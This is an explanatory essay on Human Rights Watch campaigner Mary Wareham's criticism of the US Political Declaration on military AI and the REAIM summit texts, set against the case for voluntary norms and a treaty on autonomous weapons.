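# Mary Wareham and Human Rights Watch on the US Political Declaration on military AI and the REAIM summits

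## Wareham, the US declaration and the REAIM summits

Mary Wareham is a disarmament campaigner from New Zealand who spent most of her career at Human Rights Watch. From 2012 she campaigned there for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which campaigners call "killer robots". In 2023 the United States and the hosts of a new series of summits began to offer governments voluntary norms on military AI instead, which states endorse politically but which do not bind them in law. Wareham argued that these fall short of a treaty.

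The dispute concerns three documents. The United States drafted the first, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The other two, the Call to Action and the Blueprint for Action, came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

### From landmines to killer robots

Wareham worked on landmines before she turned to military AI. She took two degrees in political science in Wellington and spent a year as a researcher for the New Zealand parliament before joining the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation in 1996, according to the author profile *Mary Wareham*, at Just Security. There she helped the activist Jody Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with Williams. She moved to Human Rights Watch in 1998 and ran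 the Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether states comply with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. From 2006 to 2008 she led Oxfam New Zealand's work towards an arms trade treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

By 2012 she was back at Human Rights Watch as advocacy director of its Arms Division. That October the organisation invited a dozen activists to discuss military investment in AI. Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that they shared a worry about weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. They founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots) to get such weapons banned before armies fielded them. She coordinated the coalition until March 2021, when it had 172 member organisations in 62 countries. Then she handed it over to its staff and went home to New Zealand, keeping her job at Human Rights Watch. When the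 US declaration appeared in 2023, she therefore spoke for Human Rights Watch and no longer for the coalition, though both want the same treaty.

Wareham became deputy director of Human Rights Watch's Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division in 2024 and managed its arms programme, according to the organisation's staff page, *Mary Wareham*. By January 2026 Human Rights Watch listed her as a former deputy director, without giving a leaving date or a new post. She was still posting on Bluesky as its arms director in July 2025 (Wareham, 2025), so she probably left in the second half of that year.

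### Autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human input. A person decides to activate it, but nobody chooses the particular vehicle or person it hits, and the people who launched it may not know in advance which one that will be. Such a weapon does not have to use AI, though AI can greatly widen the range of things it can recognise.

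Military AI is a far bigger category. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary on the US text, count payroll, accounting and the screening of personnel for promotion as uses of military AI, alongside the analysis of intelligence. (Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, took part in drafting the declaration. Chris Jenks, a US Army adviser on the law of war, did not.)

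Decision-support software, including programs that recommend targets, falls between payroll software and autonomous weapons. If a program flags a building and an officer approves the strike, the weapon used is not autonomous by the definition above, even if the officer took only five seconds to decide. The danger in that case is automation bias, in which people trust the machine too much and approve its recommendations by reflex. The US declaration and the REAIM documents cover such software, but a treaty limited to autonomous weapons systems would not.

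The two camps also use different standards for the human role. Treaty supporters want "meaningful human control" over every use of force, meaning that people understand the system, can predict what it will do, and limit where and how long it operates. The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require manual control and which critics call undefined.

### The Geneva talks

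States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose meetings take place in Geneva. The first meetings were informal. In 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they endorsed guiding principles the group had drafted. After that, the group's task was to consider proposals and work out possible measures "by consensus".

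Consensus here means that a single objecting state can stop a decision, so no majority, however large, can open treaty negotiations on its own. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that under this rule governments had tabled many working papers by 2023 but still had no agreed definition of the weapons under discussion. They also had not decided between a binding instrument and a non-binding text, although a clear majority favoured a binding one.

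The United States was among the states opposed. It held that existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons, and that the group should produce guidance on how to follow it. In May 2023 the United States proposed draft articles to that effect with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles covered prohibited weapons, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, proportionality, precautions and accountability, and drew largely on conclusions the group had already accepted. The group adopted neither these articles nor the rival proposals, and the session ended with four sets of non-binding conclusions.

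Some treaty supporters therefore wanted to move the negotiations out of the CCW. Governments had negotiated both the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions at standalone diplomatic conferences, and Wareham had worked on both campaigns. The other precedent was the UN General Assembly, where states drafted the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. They had not done so by late November 2026, when *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026) counted 13 years of UN talks without binding rules.

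### The Political Declaration

The State Department published the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the Hague summit. Much of its content came from the Pentagon's own existing rules, including its 2020 AI ethics principles and Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which it had updated the month before. The first version contained twelve best practices. No other government publicly endorsed the declaration for months.

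The United States then renegotiated the wording with other governments and relaunched the declaration in November 2023. The count of endorsers rose quickly, which is why different sources give different figures:

- Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November, as Steene and Jenks report.
- Later that month the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) named 45 states besides the United States.
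- Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon news story of 22 November, put the total at 47.
- In January 2024 a Pentagon official, Michael Horowitz, gave a figure of 51 including the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* (2024). He acknowledged that China and Russia were not taking part.
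- When the endorsers held their first plenary meeting, in March 2024, there were 54 of them, by the count in Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They planned three working groups.

The November text, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces in full, replaces the twelve practices with ten measures, four of which matter most. All ten use the word "should".

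The first of these is that states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of military AI within their existing obligations. Steene and Jenks add that other steps could qualify, such as training in the law of war or a procedure for reporting violations.

The declaration says senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. This measure does not mention the use of a system after deployment, but Steene and Jenks say other paragraphs cover it. They cite Directive 3000.09 as an example of senior oversight. Horowitz explained that the directive requires several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

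Testing should be "appropriate and rigorous" and continue throughout a system's life. If the system keeps learning after deployment, states should also monitor it to check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

Lastly, states should build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A human does not have to operate these safeguards. Steene and Jenks give the example of self-destruct systems on space-launch vehicles, which are autonomous because they react faster than a person could.

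The other six measures ask states to adopt the principles within their armed forces, reduce unintended bias, exercise appropriate care, train personnel, define each system's uses explicitly, and make its design and data open to audit by their own defence personnel. According to Steene and Jenks, the drafters did not intend to give outsiders any right to inspect.

Endorsing states also pledge to implement the measures, publish "appropriate information" about how they do so, and continue meeting. They agree that these commitments are without prejudice to talks in other forums, which include the CCW. None of the ten measures prohibits a type of weapon, and the declaration creates no body to check compliance. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the declaration does not add to any state's legal obligations.

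Most changes to the declaration between February and November were small. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, notes a few additions: "proactive" rather than "deliberate" steps against bias, a requirement that development methods be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable, and a first mention of automation bias. The November text contains a pledge to continue discussions, although Depp writes that the revision dropped it.

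Two deletions matter more. The February version stated that weapons should keep "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* reported at the time. The November text omits that phrase, but it still refers to a responsible human chain of command and includes the training measure, which is meant to let personnel make "context-informed judgments" about the systems they use or approve.

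By November the declaration had also lost its nuclear clause. In February the United States had proposed that states keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to deciding to use nuclear weapons and carrying out that decision. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* led with the provision. According to Depp, many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. On that account, they objected to nuclear weapons themselves, not to human control over them.

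### The Hague Call to Action

The Dutch government organised the first REAIM summit, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The official list of endorsers from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including the United States and China. Press reports often give a figure of about 60, perhaps because the Dutch foreign minister told the closing session that "more than 60 countries" had already signed up (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa are not on the list. The organisers had not invited Russia.

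The Call to Action of REAIM (2023) consists of 25 short points, none of which contains the word "weapon". The endorsers pledge to work to ensure that people "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use AI. They reiterate the importance of human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", but do not define oversight or specify how much of it a use of force requires. They also acknowledge that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause inadvertent harm if it adopts AI before enough testing.

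The endorsers stress that military AI must comply with existing legal obligations, but they do not call for new international law. They invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission to work out how to define military AI and set out the conditions for governing it.

### The Seoul Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024) reports that 96 nations sent government representatives. The resulting Blueprint for Action was supported by 61 states, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The United States endorsed it, but China,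 which had endorsed the Hague text, did not. Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, includes China among roughly 30 governments that attended without signing.

The second text, the Blueprint of REAIM (2024), is more specific. It lists AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems for combat as separate applications that may need particular attention, along with cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Its endorsers acknowledge that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that "appropriate human involvement" needs to be maintained, including through measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". This wording combines "judgement", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term campaigners prefer, and "appropriate" is also the US term.

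The nuclear clause returned at the Seoul summit, with almost the same wording as the US draft of February 2023. It now included the phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which seems to answer the objection that Depp describes.

The Blueprint goes a little further on new law than the Call to Action. Its endorsers say states should have national strategies, standards and "legislation as appropriate", and they commit to discussing further measures, "including through international normative frameworks". A normative framework could be a treaty or another voluntary text. The CCW group's mandate uses much the same term, and the group's members had never agreed which of the two they were working towards. The endorsers take note of the CCW talks and of a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and stress that all these efforts should complement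 one another. They do not ask anyone to start negotiating a treaty, and they do not want work on responsible AI to hamper research and development.

The REAIM summits continued in A Coruña in 2026. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists neither the United States nor China as an endorser.

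## Wareham's and Human Rights Watch's case against voluntary norms

Wareham and Human Rights Watch made three claims against voluntary norms, often within a single paragraph:

- Voluntary norms are too weak, because they prohibit nothing and bind nobody.
- They divert effort from a treaty, because governments that oppose one can endorse a declaration and appear to be acting.
- They ease investment in autonomous weapons, because they approve development as long as it follows existing law.

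Anyone can check that the Political Declaration prohibits nothing by reading it, but showing that it caused diversion or extra investment would require knowing what governments would have done without it.

### The review of Directive 3000.09

The criticism began on 14 February 2023, two days before the United States published the declaration, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released a review of the Pentagon's updated Directive 3000.09. Many of the review's objections also applied to the declaration, because it took much of its content from Pentagon rules.

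In their review of the directive, Human Rights Watch and the clinic accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies for these weapons. They also welcomed a new requirement that designers limit the area in which a system can operate, not only the time. But they called the directive "an inadequate response" to the dangers, largely because it kept the loopholes of the 2012 version.

One loophole is a waiver that lets certain officials skip the directive's senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch also doubted that the reviews took place at all. A Pentagon spokesperson had said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one, and at a briefing in January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether that had changed. But there may have been nothing to review. The Congressional Research Service, which the review cites on the same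 point, had said that no such weapon was known to be under development in the United States, though this explanation appears only in a footnote. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, and Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make the process transparent.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch agreed that judgment matters, but pointed out that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides. Of its objections, this one bears most directly on the declaration, whose February text used the same phrase.

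The Pentagon had also deleted several references to "control", a word that US diplomats had repeatedly resisted in international talks. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep it because control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon. An official replied that the deletion was for "technical accuracy" and that it was "cleaner" to speak of judgment alone. The review's example is not a very good one, though. The deleted words, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", sound like a reference to hacking or capture and have little to do with whether a person controls the decision to fire.

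Some smaller edits suggested the same thing. The 2012 directive was meant to "ensure" that systems were robust, while the new one called for tests that give "sufficient confidence". The Pentagon had also redefined "unintended engagement", which the directive exists to prevent. The term used to mean damage to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, and now meant the use of force against them. On Human Rights Watch's reading, a strike that hit its intended target but also wrecked civilian infrastructure would no longer count. The Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the definition.

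The claim about investment also first appears here. Human Rights Watch and the clinic concluded that the directive "facilitates" the development and acquisition of autonomous weapons, provided they comply with existing law, Pentagon procedures and ethical principles. It also permits sales abroad, after which the United States would no longer have exclusive control of the weapons. Crediting Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, they added that the directive's more detailed procedures might even speed up development.

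Wareham and Human Rights Watch compared the directive with the treaty they wanted. The treaty would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It would require meaningful human control in any use of other autonomous weapons. The directive contains neither ban, since officials can approve any autonomous weapon that passes review.

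### Wareham's first response to the declaration

Wareham posted two comments on the day the declaration came out, and Gizmodo reproduced both. "Now is not the time for countries to tinker with flawed political declarations", she wrote, and she warned that such declarations "pave the way for a future of automated killing". She urged the United States to help negotiate new law instead.

In the other post, she objected that the United States was offering the declaration as an "interim step" after opposing new law for a decade. She wrote that this showed "how the Pentagon is still in charge".

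The argument about the interim step is the better one, because a step is only interim if something follows it. About two weeks later, in Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* (2023), a State Department spokesman said "it is not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". He did not rule out a treaty permanently, but argued that states first had to agree on how existing law already restricts these weapons. He added that treaty supporters could back a joint proposal by the United States and five allies as an "intermediate step". According to Wareham, however, treaty negotiations had by then been called premature for ten years.

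Wareham called the declaration "flawed", and in March she was "disappointed". Stop Killer Robots, the coalition she no longer spoke for, was much harsher. Its government relations manager, Ousman Noor, called the declaration "toxic", told states to "avoid it entirely", and described it as the most backward position any state had taken in years. (Gizmodo's headline, *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon's directive 'the most backwards position'*, is misleading because Noor was attacking the declaration, not the directive.)

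Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) makes one argument that Wareham's posts do not. In their joint proposal at the UN, the United States and its five allies had accepted that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The declaration does neither, so the coalition called it a step back from the United States' own position. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the declaration complemented the joint proposal and did not replace it. That fairly answers the charge of retreat, since the United States went on to table a fuller version of the proposal that May, but it does not answer the complaint that the declaration itself sets no limits.

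Stop Killer Robots also complained that the American and Dutch governments released the two texts together at the closing ceremony in The Hague, which left participants no chance to discuss either one.

### The Belén Communiqué

Wareham set out the whole case on 6 March 2023, in a statement she delivered to the CCW's expert group in Geneva and in a Just Security article, *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. She wrote the article with Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch who also lectures at Harvard Law School. The article and the statement share much of their wording.

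Both compare the American and Dutch texts with the Belén Communiqué, which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states had adopted at a conference in Costa Rica on 23 and 24 February. Its signatories called meaningful human control "paramount" and asked for the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. They did not choose a forum, but they mentioned "other multilateral fora" besides the CCW. Wareham also wanted to leave the CCW, and told its delegates in Geneva that it was "a convenient talk shop".

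Docherty and Wareham judged the communiqué "significantly stronger" than the other two texts because it called for a treaty, even though it is also a political statement and no more binding than the Political Declaration. So they objected to governments offering non-binding texts in place of a treaty, not to non-binding texts as such.

All three claims appear in both the article and the statement. On weakness, Docherty and Wareham wrote that the American and Dutch initiatives failed to address the need for new international law, and they quoted the coalition's description of both as "vague and incoherent". The texts of the two initiatives are enough to support this claim, since neither contains a prohibition or a call for one.

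Wareham and Human Rights Watch also argued that voluntary measures could be a diversion, because they may appeal to countries that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something". Wareham's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* listed codes of conduct, non-binding principles and "clarifications of how existing IHL applies" (international humanitarian law) as examples. The United States and its allies were proposing such clarifications at the same meeting, so she was rejecting their proposals there as well as the declaration.

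The article names India, Russia and the United States as the main opponents of treaty talks, but in March 2023 only the United States was using voluntary texts to appear active. It had produced one of its own, whereas India had not endorsed the Hague Call to Action and the summit's organisers had not invited Russia.

Docherty and Wareham wrote that both texts accept the continued development and acquisition of autonomous weapons if these comply with existing law, processes and ethical principles. They argued that the initiatives "could facilitate even greater investments in these weapons" instead of creating adequate controls. They had adapted this argument from criticism of the Pentagon's directive, about which the International Human Rights Clinic used almost the same sentence when it announced its review in February.

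The argument fits the directive better, because officials use the directive to approve particular weapons, while the declaration approves none. The Call to Action does not contain the word "weapon", so the claim that it accepts autonomous weapons is an inference. Docherty and Wareham had one good piece of evidence, the Call's warning that armed forces may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly, which does read like encouragement to buy. They gave no spending figures and named no programme that had grown because of either text, and they could not have, because both texts were less than three weeks old. They worded their claim as a prediction, with "could" in the article and "we fear" in Wareham's statement.

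### "No restraint"

The United States revised the declaration in November 2023, and by the spring of 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General that May, Human Rights Watch used stronger language than before, writing that voluntary commitments such as the US declaration "are completely insufficient and provide no restraint". The submission did not discuss what the revision had changed.

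The phrase "no restraint" is accurate if it means that the declaration forbids nothing. To show that the declaration has not affected anyone's behaviour, the submission would need evidence about what the endorsing states did, and it has none.

It does give a fuller account of why law would work better. A treaty promotes compliance among its members and can require them to report on what they do, submit to verification and meet regularly to review progress. Human Rights Watch also argued from experience that treaties can influence states that never join, and even non-state armed groups, by building norms and stigmatising the worst weapons. Its precedent was the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons in advance. It conceded that those lasers are a narrower class of weapon than autonomous systems. (The protocol belongs to the CCW, the forum in which Human Rights Watch now considered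 negotiations "impossible".)

If a treaty can influence governments it does not bind, perhaps a voluntary norm can too. Human Rights Watch did not address this objection. The best reply is probably that stigma depends on a clear rule. People can condemn a government for using a banned weapon, but it is hard to shame one for failing to exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment when nobody has defined the term.

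The submission says little about diversion, but Wareham gave Australia as an example of it in an article published by Human Rights Watch (2024) on 4 June 2024. She noted that Australia supported the US declaration but had told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that "the time is not yet ripe" for a legally binding instrument. She repeated that measures like the declaration "provide no restraint".

Australia fits the claim about diversion in that it opposes a treaty and can point to a voluntary text instead. But by Wareham's own account, it had been calling a treaty premature for a decade, so the declaration cannot have caused its opposition. At most, the declaration made that opposition easier to defend. Stronger evidence of diversion would be a government that had backed a treaty and lost interest after endorsing the declaration, and Wareham did not name one.

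Human Rights Watch's own figures make it hard to believe that the declaration diverted much support from a treaty. In February 2023 it counted more than 70 countries that wanted a treaty. The May 2024 submission cites a count of more than 110 by the coalition's research project. The two counts may use different methods, and support might have grown faster without the declaration, but it did not visibly fall during the declaration's first year.

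### What the campaigners said about Seoul

On 26 August 2024, two weeks before the Seoul summit, Wareham commented on a new report in which the UN Secretary-General repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. She said in Human Rights Watch's news release *Killer Robots* (2024) that the broad support for action "should spur governments to start negotiations without delay". The release did not mention REAIM.

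The Stop Killer Robots coalition criticized the summit before it met. *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) predicted that it was "unlikely to deliver". The coalition warned states not to "get distracted" by initiatives that do not seriously engage with the consequences of military AI already in use. It was referring to decision-support systems, especially the one Israel had used in Gaza to suggest people as targets. The coalition argued that a summit on responsible AI should say whether that practice was acceptable, and it saw "little utility" in the discussions if the summit could not do so.

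The coalition also objected to the arms industry's part in the event. The Seoul summit was to include an exhibition of military AI, and companies that develop such systems were to take part. Stop Killer Robots argued that this put forward the views of people with "a vested interest" in wider adoption. This objection is a more concrete version of the claim about investment than Wareham had offered, though it concerns who attended the summit and not what governments agreed there.

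No comment by Wareham on the Seoul summit itself has come to light. The closest is her speech to the CCW's annual meeting that November, *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting Discussion*, in which Wareham (2024) said the time for "principles, declarations, codes of conduct, best practices, and other voluntary measures" had passed. That description covers the Seoul Blueprint, which was then two months old, but it also covers every other voluntary text, so it would be wrong to present it as her verdict on Seoul.

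The coalition had wanted governments to use the General Assembly that autumn to order treaty negotiations. Instead, on 2 December, 166 countries voted for a resolution that set up a new forum to discuss autonomous weapons, with 3 against and 15 abstaining. In *Killer Robots* (2024), Human Rights Watch's response to the vote, Wareham took the result as proof of a "strong appetite" for dealing with the problem.

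The coalition made much the same complaint at the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that neither the Hague nor the Seoul text contained binding rules or even advised that new ones were necessary, and it expected no more from the third text.

### The June 2026 briefing

In June 2026, after Wareham had left, Human Rights Watch gave the voluntary initiatives some credit, which she had not done in 2023 or 2024. It prepared a briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), for governments holding informal talks on military AI at the UN in Geneva, and wrote there that initiatives such as the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents "have raised awareness and surfaced areas of shared concern".

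Human Rights Watch's main complaint had also changed. In 2023 Wareham and Docherty had faulted the declaration for relying on existing law. The organization now objected that the word "responsibility" was too abstract and that using it "risks erasing the obligations that states already owe under international law" and hiding where new rules are needed.

Targeting software shows the problem most clearly. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system flagged, often only confirming that the target was male. Such an officer may well be "responsible" for the strike, in that they can be held to account afterwards, but that does not mean they made the checks the law requires. Human Rights Watch added that a military that chooses a faster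 system cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

Surprisingly, Human Rights Watch recommended that states set up a process for developing "common good practices" on testing, legal reviews, auditing and reporting, and reviewing operations afterwards. It argued that militaries were fielding AI before anyone had reliably and independently tested it. Commanders who cannot foresee how a system will behave cannot judge whether an attack with it would be lawful. Testing is also harder for AI than for older technology, because engineers cannot formally verify most AI systems and have to rely on simulations and trials, which reveal only some of the ways a system can fail.

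The Political Declaration already covers testing, legal reviews and auditing. The briefing does not ask for the good practices to be binding, and good-practice documents usually are not. The briefing also calls on states to clarify how existing law applies to military AI. In March 2023, Wareham had listed such clarifications among the measures that "only pave the way" to automated killing.

The briefing differs from Wareham's objections largely because it covers a different subject. It deals with AI that helps people decide whom or what to attack, and expressly excludes autonomous weapons systems, which were the subject of her objections and for which Human Rights Watch still wanted a treaty. The organisation had already asked for better rules short of a treaty in February 2023, when it urged the Pentagon to limit its waivers and make its reviews more transparent while also calling for new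 law. The briefing also goes much further than the declaration by demanding an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place.

The difference in subject does not fully explain the change in view. The declaration always covered far more than autonomous weapons, as US officials had pointed out in March 2023, but Wareham judged it almost entirely as a poor substitute for a treaty on them. Three years later, her former organisation judged it as a text on military AI in general. It still found the declaration inadequate but no longer dismissed shared practices.

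Human Rights Watch had not softened its demand for rules on autonomous weapons. At the CCW in September 2026, it urged states to adopt a draft text of prohibitions and regulations "in either its current form or a stronger one" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Its appeal to the CCW showed more flexibility about the forum, because Wareham had earlier told governments to leave that body.

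## The case for voluntary norms

The American officials who defended the Political Declaration argued that the law on autonomous weapons already exists and that governments need to agree on how to apply it. They rarely argued that voluntary norms are better than law. Other defenders of the declaration and the REAIM summits made more practical arguments, mostly about what a treaty would leave out and which governments would refuse to sign it.

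### Existing law

The United States set out its position most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It argued that international humanitarian law covers every weapon used in armed conflict. Because that law binds states and people, not machines, the people who use a weapon must ensure that the attack is lawful, and the weapon does not have to make legal judgments. The United States also argued that autonomous weapons are not new. The Pentagon's definition includes the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system, which can shoot down incoming missiles and which armed forces have used for decades "without controversy".

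The same reasoning explains why US diplomats resisted the word "control". In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the CCW's expert group, the US delegation said that humanitarian law contains no requirement for "human control" as such. The 2024 submission gives two examples of why control is the wrong test. An operator may control every part of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, if they approve the strikes it recommends by reflexively pressing a button. Conversely, a US Air Force safety system takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, as the pilot would want. The United States also defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, since different weapons and situations call for different levels of judgment.

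This is a good argument against requiring manual control. It works less well against meaningful human control, which also requires people to understand the system. The operator who presses the button by reflex could easily fail that test too.

Treaty supporters reply that existing law leaves too much open. Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that at the 2021 talks, Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law requires value judgments which people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that it does not explicitly require human involvement. The ICRC (2026) has since warned that looser constraints on where armed forces use these weapons, and against what, risk eroding the limits in existing law.

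The United States is right that there is no legal vacuum, but if governments read the same law in opposite ways, telling them to apply it settles little. Clarifying the law, however, would not give treaty supporters everything they want. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Existing law allows attacks on enemy soldiers, so such a ban would require new law.

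The United States also argued against new bans on humanitarian grounds. It feared that they would hold back more precise "smart" weapons and favour "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more. Better sensors could identify targets more accurately, and a commander with good automated defences could wait for more information before striking back. This would be a strong objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but Human Rights Watch wants to ban only some and regulate the rest. The objection still applies to its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out even a weapon that proved more accurate than a soldier. Human Rights Watch accepts this partly because it thinks that being killed by such a weapon violates human dignity, no matter how accurate the weapon is.

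### The US proposals in Geneva

In December 2021 the US delegate Josh Dorosin told the expert group that the best way forward was "a non-binding code of conduct", according to NDTV's *US Rejects Killer Robots Agreement, Proposes Code of Conduct at UN*. He said it would help states behave responsibly and comply with international law. The United States wanted CCW members to spend two years considering the idea. Human Rights Watch reported that the proposal "received little support" at the review conference later that month. Human Rights Watch was not neutral, but its account is consistent with the outcome, as the conference agreed only to keep considering proposals.

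The United States was also selective about voluntary texts. The group's Belgian chair had suggested a political declaration to record its progress. Bruun reports that India, Turkey and the United States called it premature as drafted, because it went beyond the language everyone had already accepted. The United States published its own political declaration fourteen months later.

Its joint proposal with allies had more substance than the code of conduct. The six governments set it out in *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which says that nobody must design an autonomous weapon to:

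- target civilians or spread terror among them;
- carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm;
- carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible.

Developers would also have to make sure users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects as the law requires. To do this, they should test the weapon, review its legality and consider limits on its targets, where it operates and how long it runs. These are close to the elements of meaningful human control, and the sponsors even used the word "control". A commander who relies on the weapon to choose targets would have to do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance was lawful would depend partly on how well the weapon was expected to perform, what alternatives existed and how urgent the situation was.

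The proposal would prohibit some weapons and regulate the others, a "two-tier" structure that most states in the group supported by 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3*. It also gained sponsors, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists ten for that year's version, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

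But the final article says that the text creates no legal obligation, and the prohibitions mostly cover conduct that was already illegal. Human Rights Watch made the same objection to the group's own draft in January 2026, saying that the draft's first paragraphs "largely reiterate existing international humanitarian law". The objection is fair, because a government that adopted the 2023 articles would gain useful guidance on testing and planning but give up little or nothing that it could lawfully have built before.

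The State Department also put clarification before a treaty because it preferred not to start "a negotiation that is likely to fail", as it told Breaking Defense in written answers in March 2023. It said that governments still had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It added that states could put the joint proposal into practice immediately.

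The State Department's point about definitions has become weaker over time. In August 2024 the British disarmament group Article 36 welcomed a draft definition and called the shared understanding behind it "a useful basis for proceeding with treaty negotiations" (*A36 comments on 26 July rolling text*, 2024). By December 2025 the expert group had provisionally agreed to describe these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The 2023 joint proposal used the same three verbs. The agreement is conditional, since nothing is final until the group agrees on everything, but the ICRC judged a version of the group's draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for opening treaty negotiations. The State Department's point about purpose was stronger, because states that want to ban weapons aimed at people and states that want to apply existing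 law are trying to solve different problems.

### Most military AI is not a weapon

The State Department told Breaking Defense that the Geneva talks dealt only with weapons, a much narrower subject than the declaration covers. Steene and Jenks insist that "military AI capabilities" is "not a euphemism for AI-enabled weapons". The summits were just as broad. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the Hague meeting was the first major event to widen the debate beyond autonomous weapons, and its sessions covered nuclear risks and ways to reduce civilian harm.

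Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) faulted the American and Dutch texts for failing to "regulate autonomy in weapons systems", but their drafters had not set out to do that. Wareham's criticism therefore does not answer the point about scope. Software that recommends targets can contribute to a great many deaths, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

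But the gap in a weapons treaty is no reason to oppose one, because a government can endorse general practices for military AI and also negotiate a ban on certain weapons. The United States itself called the two efforts "complementary".

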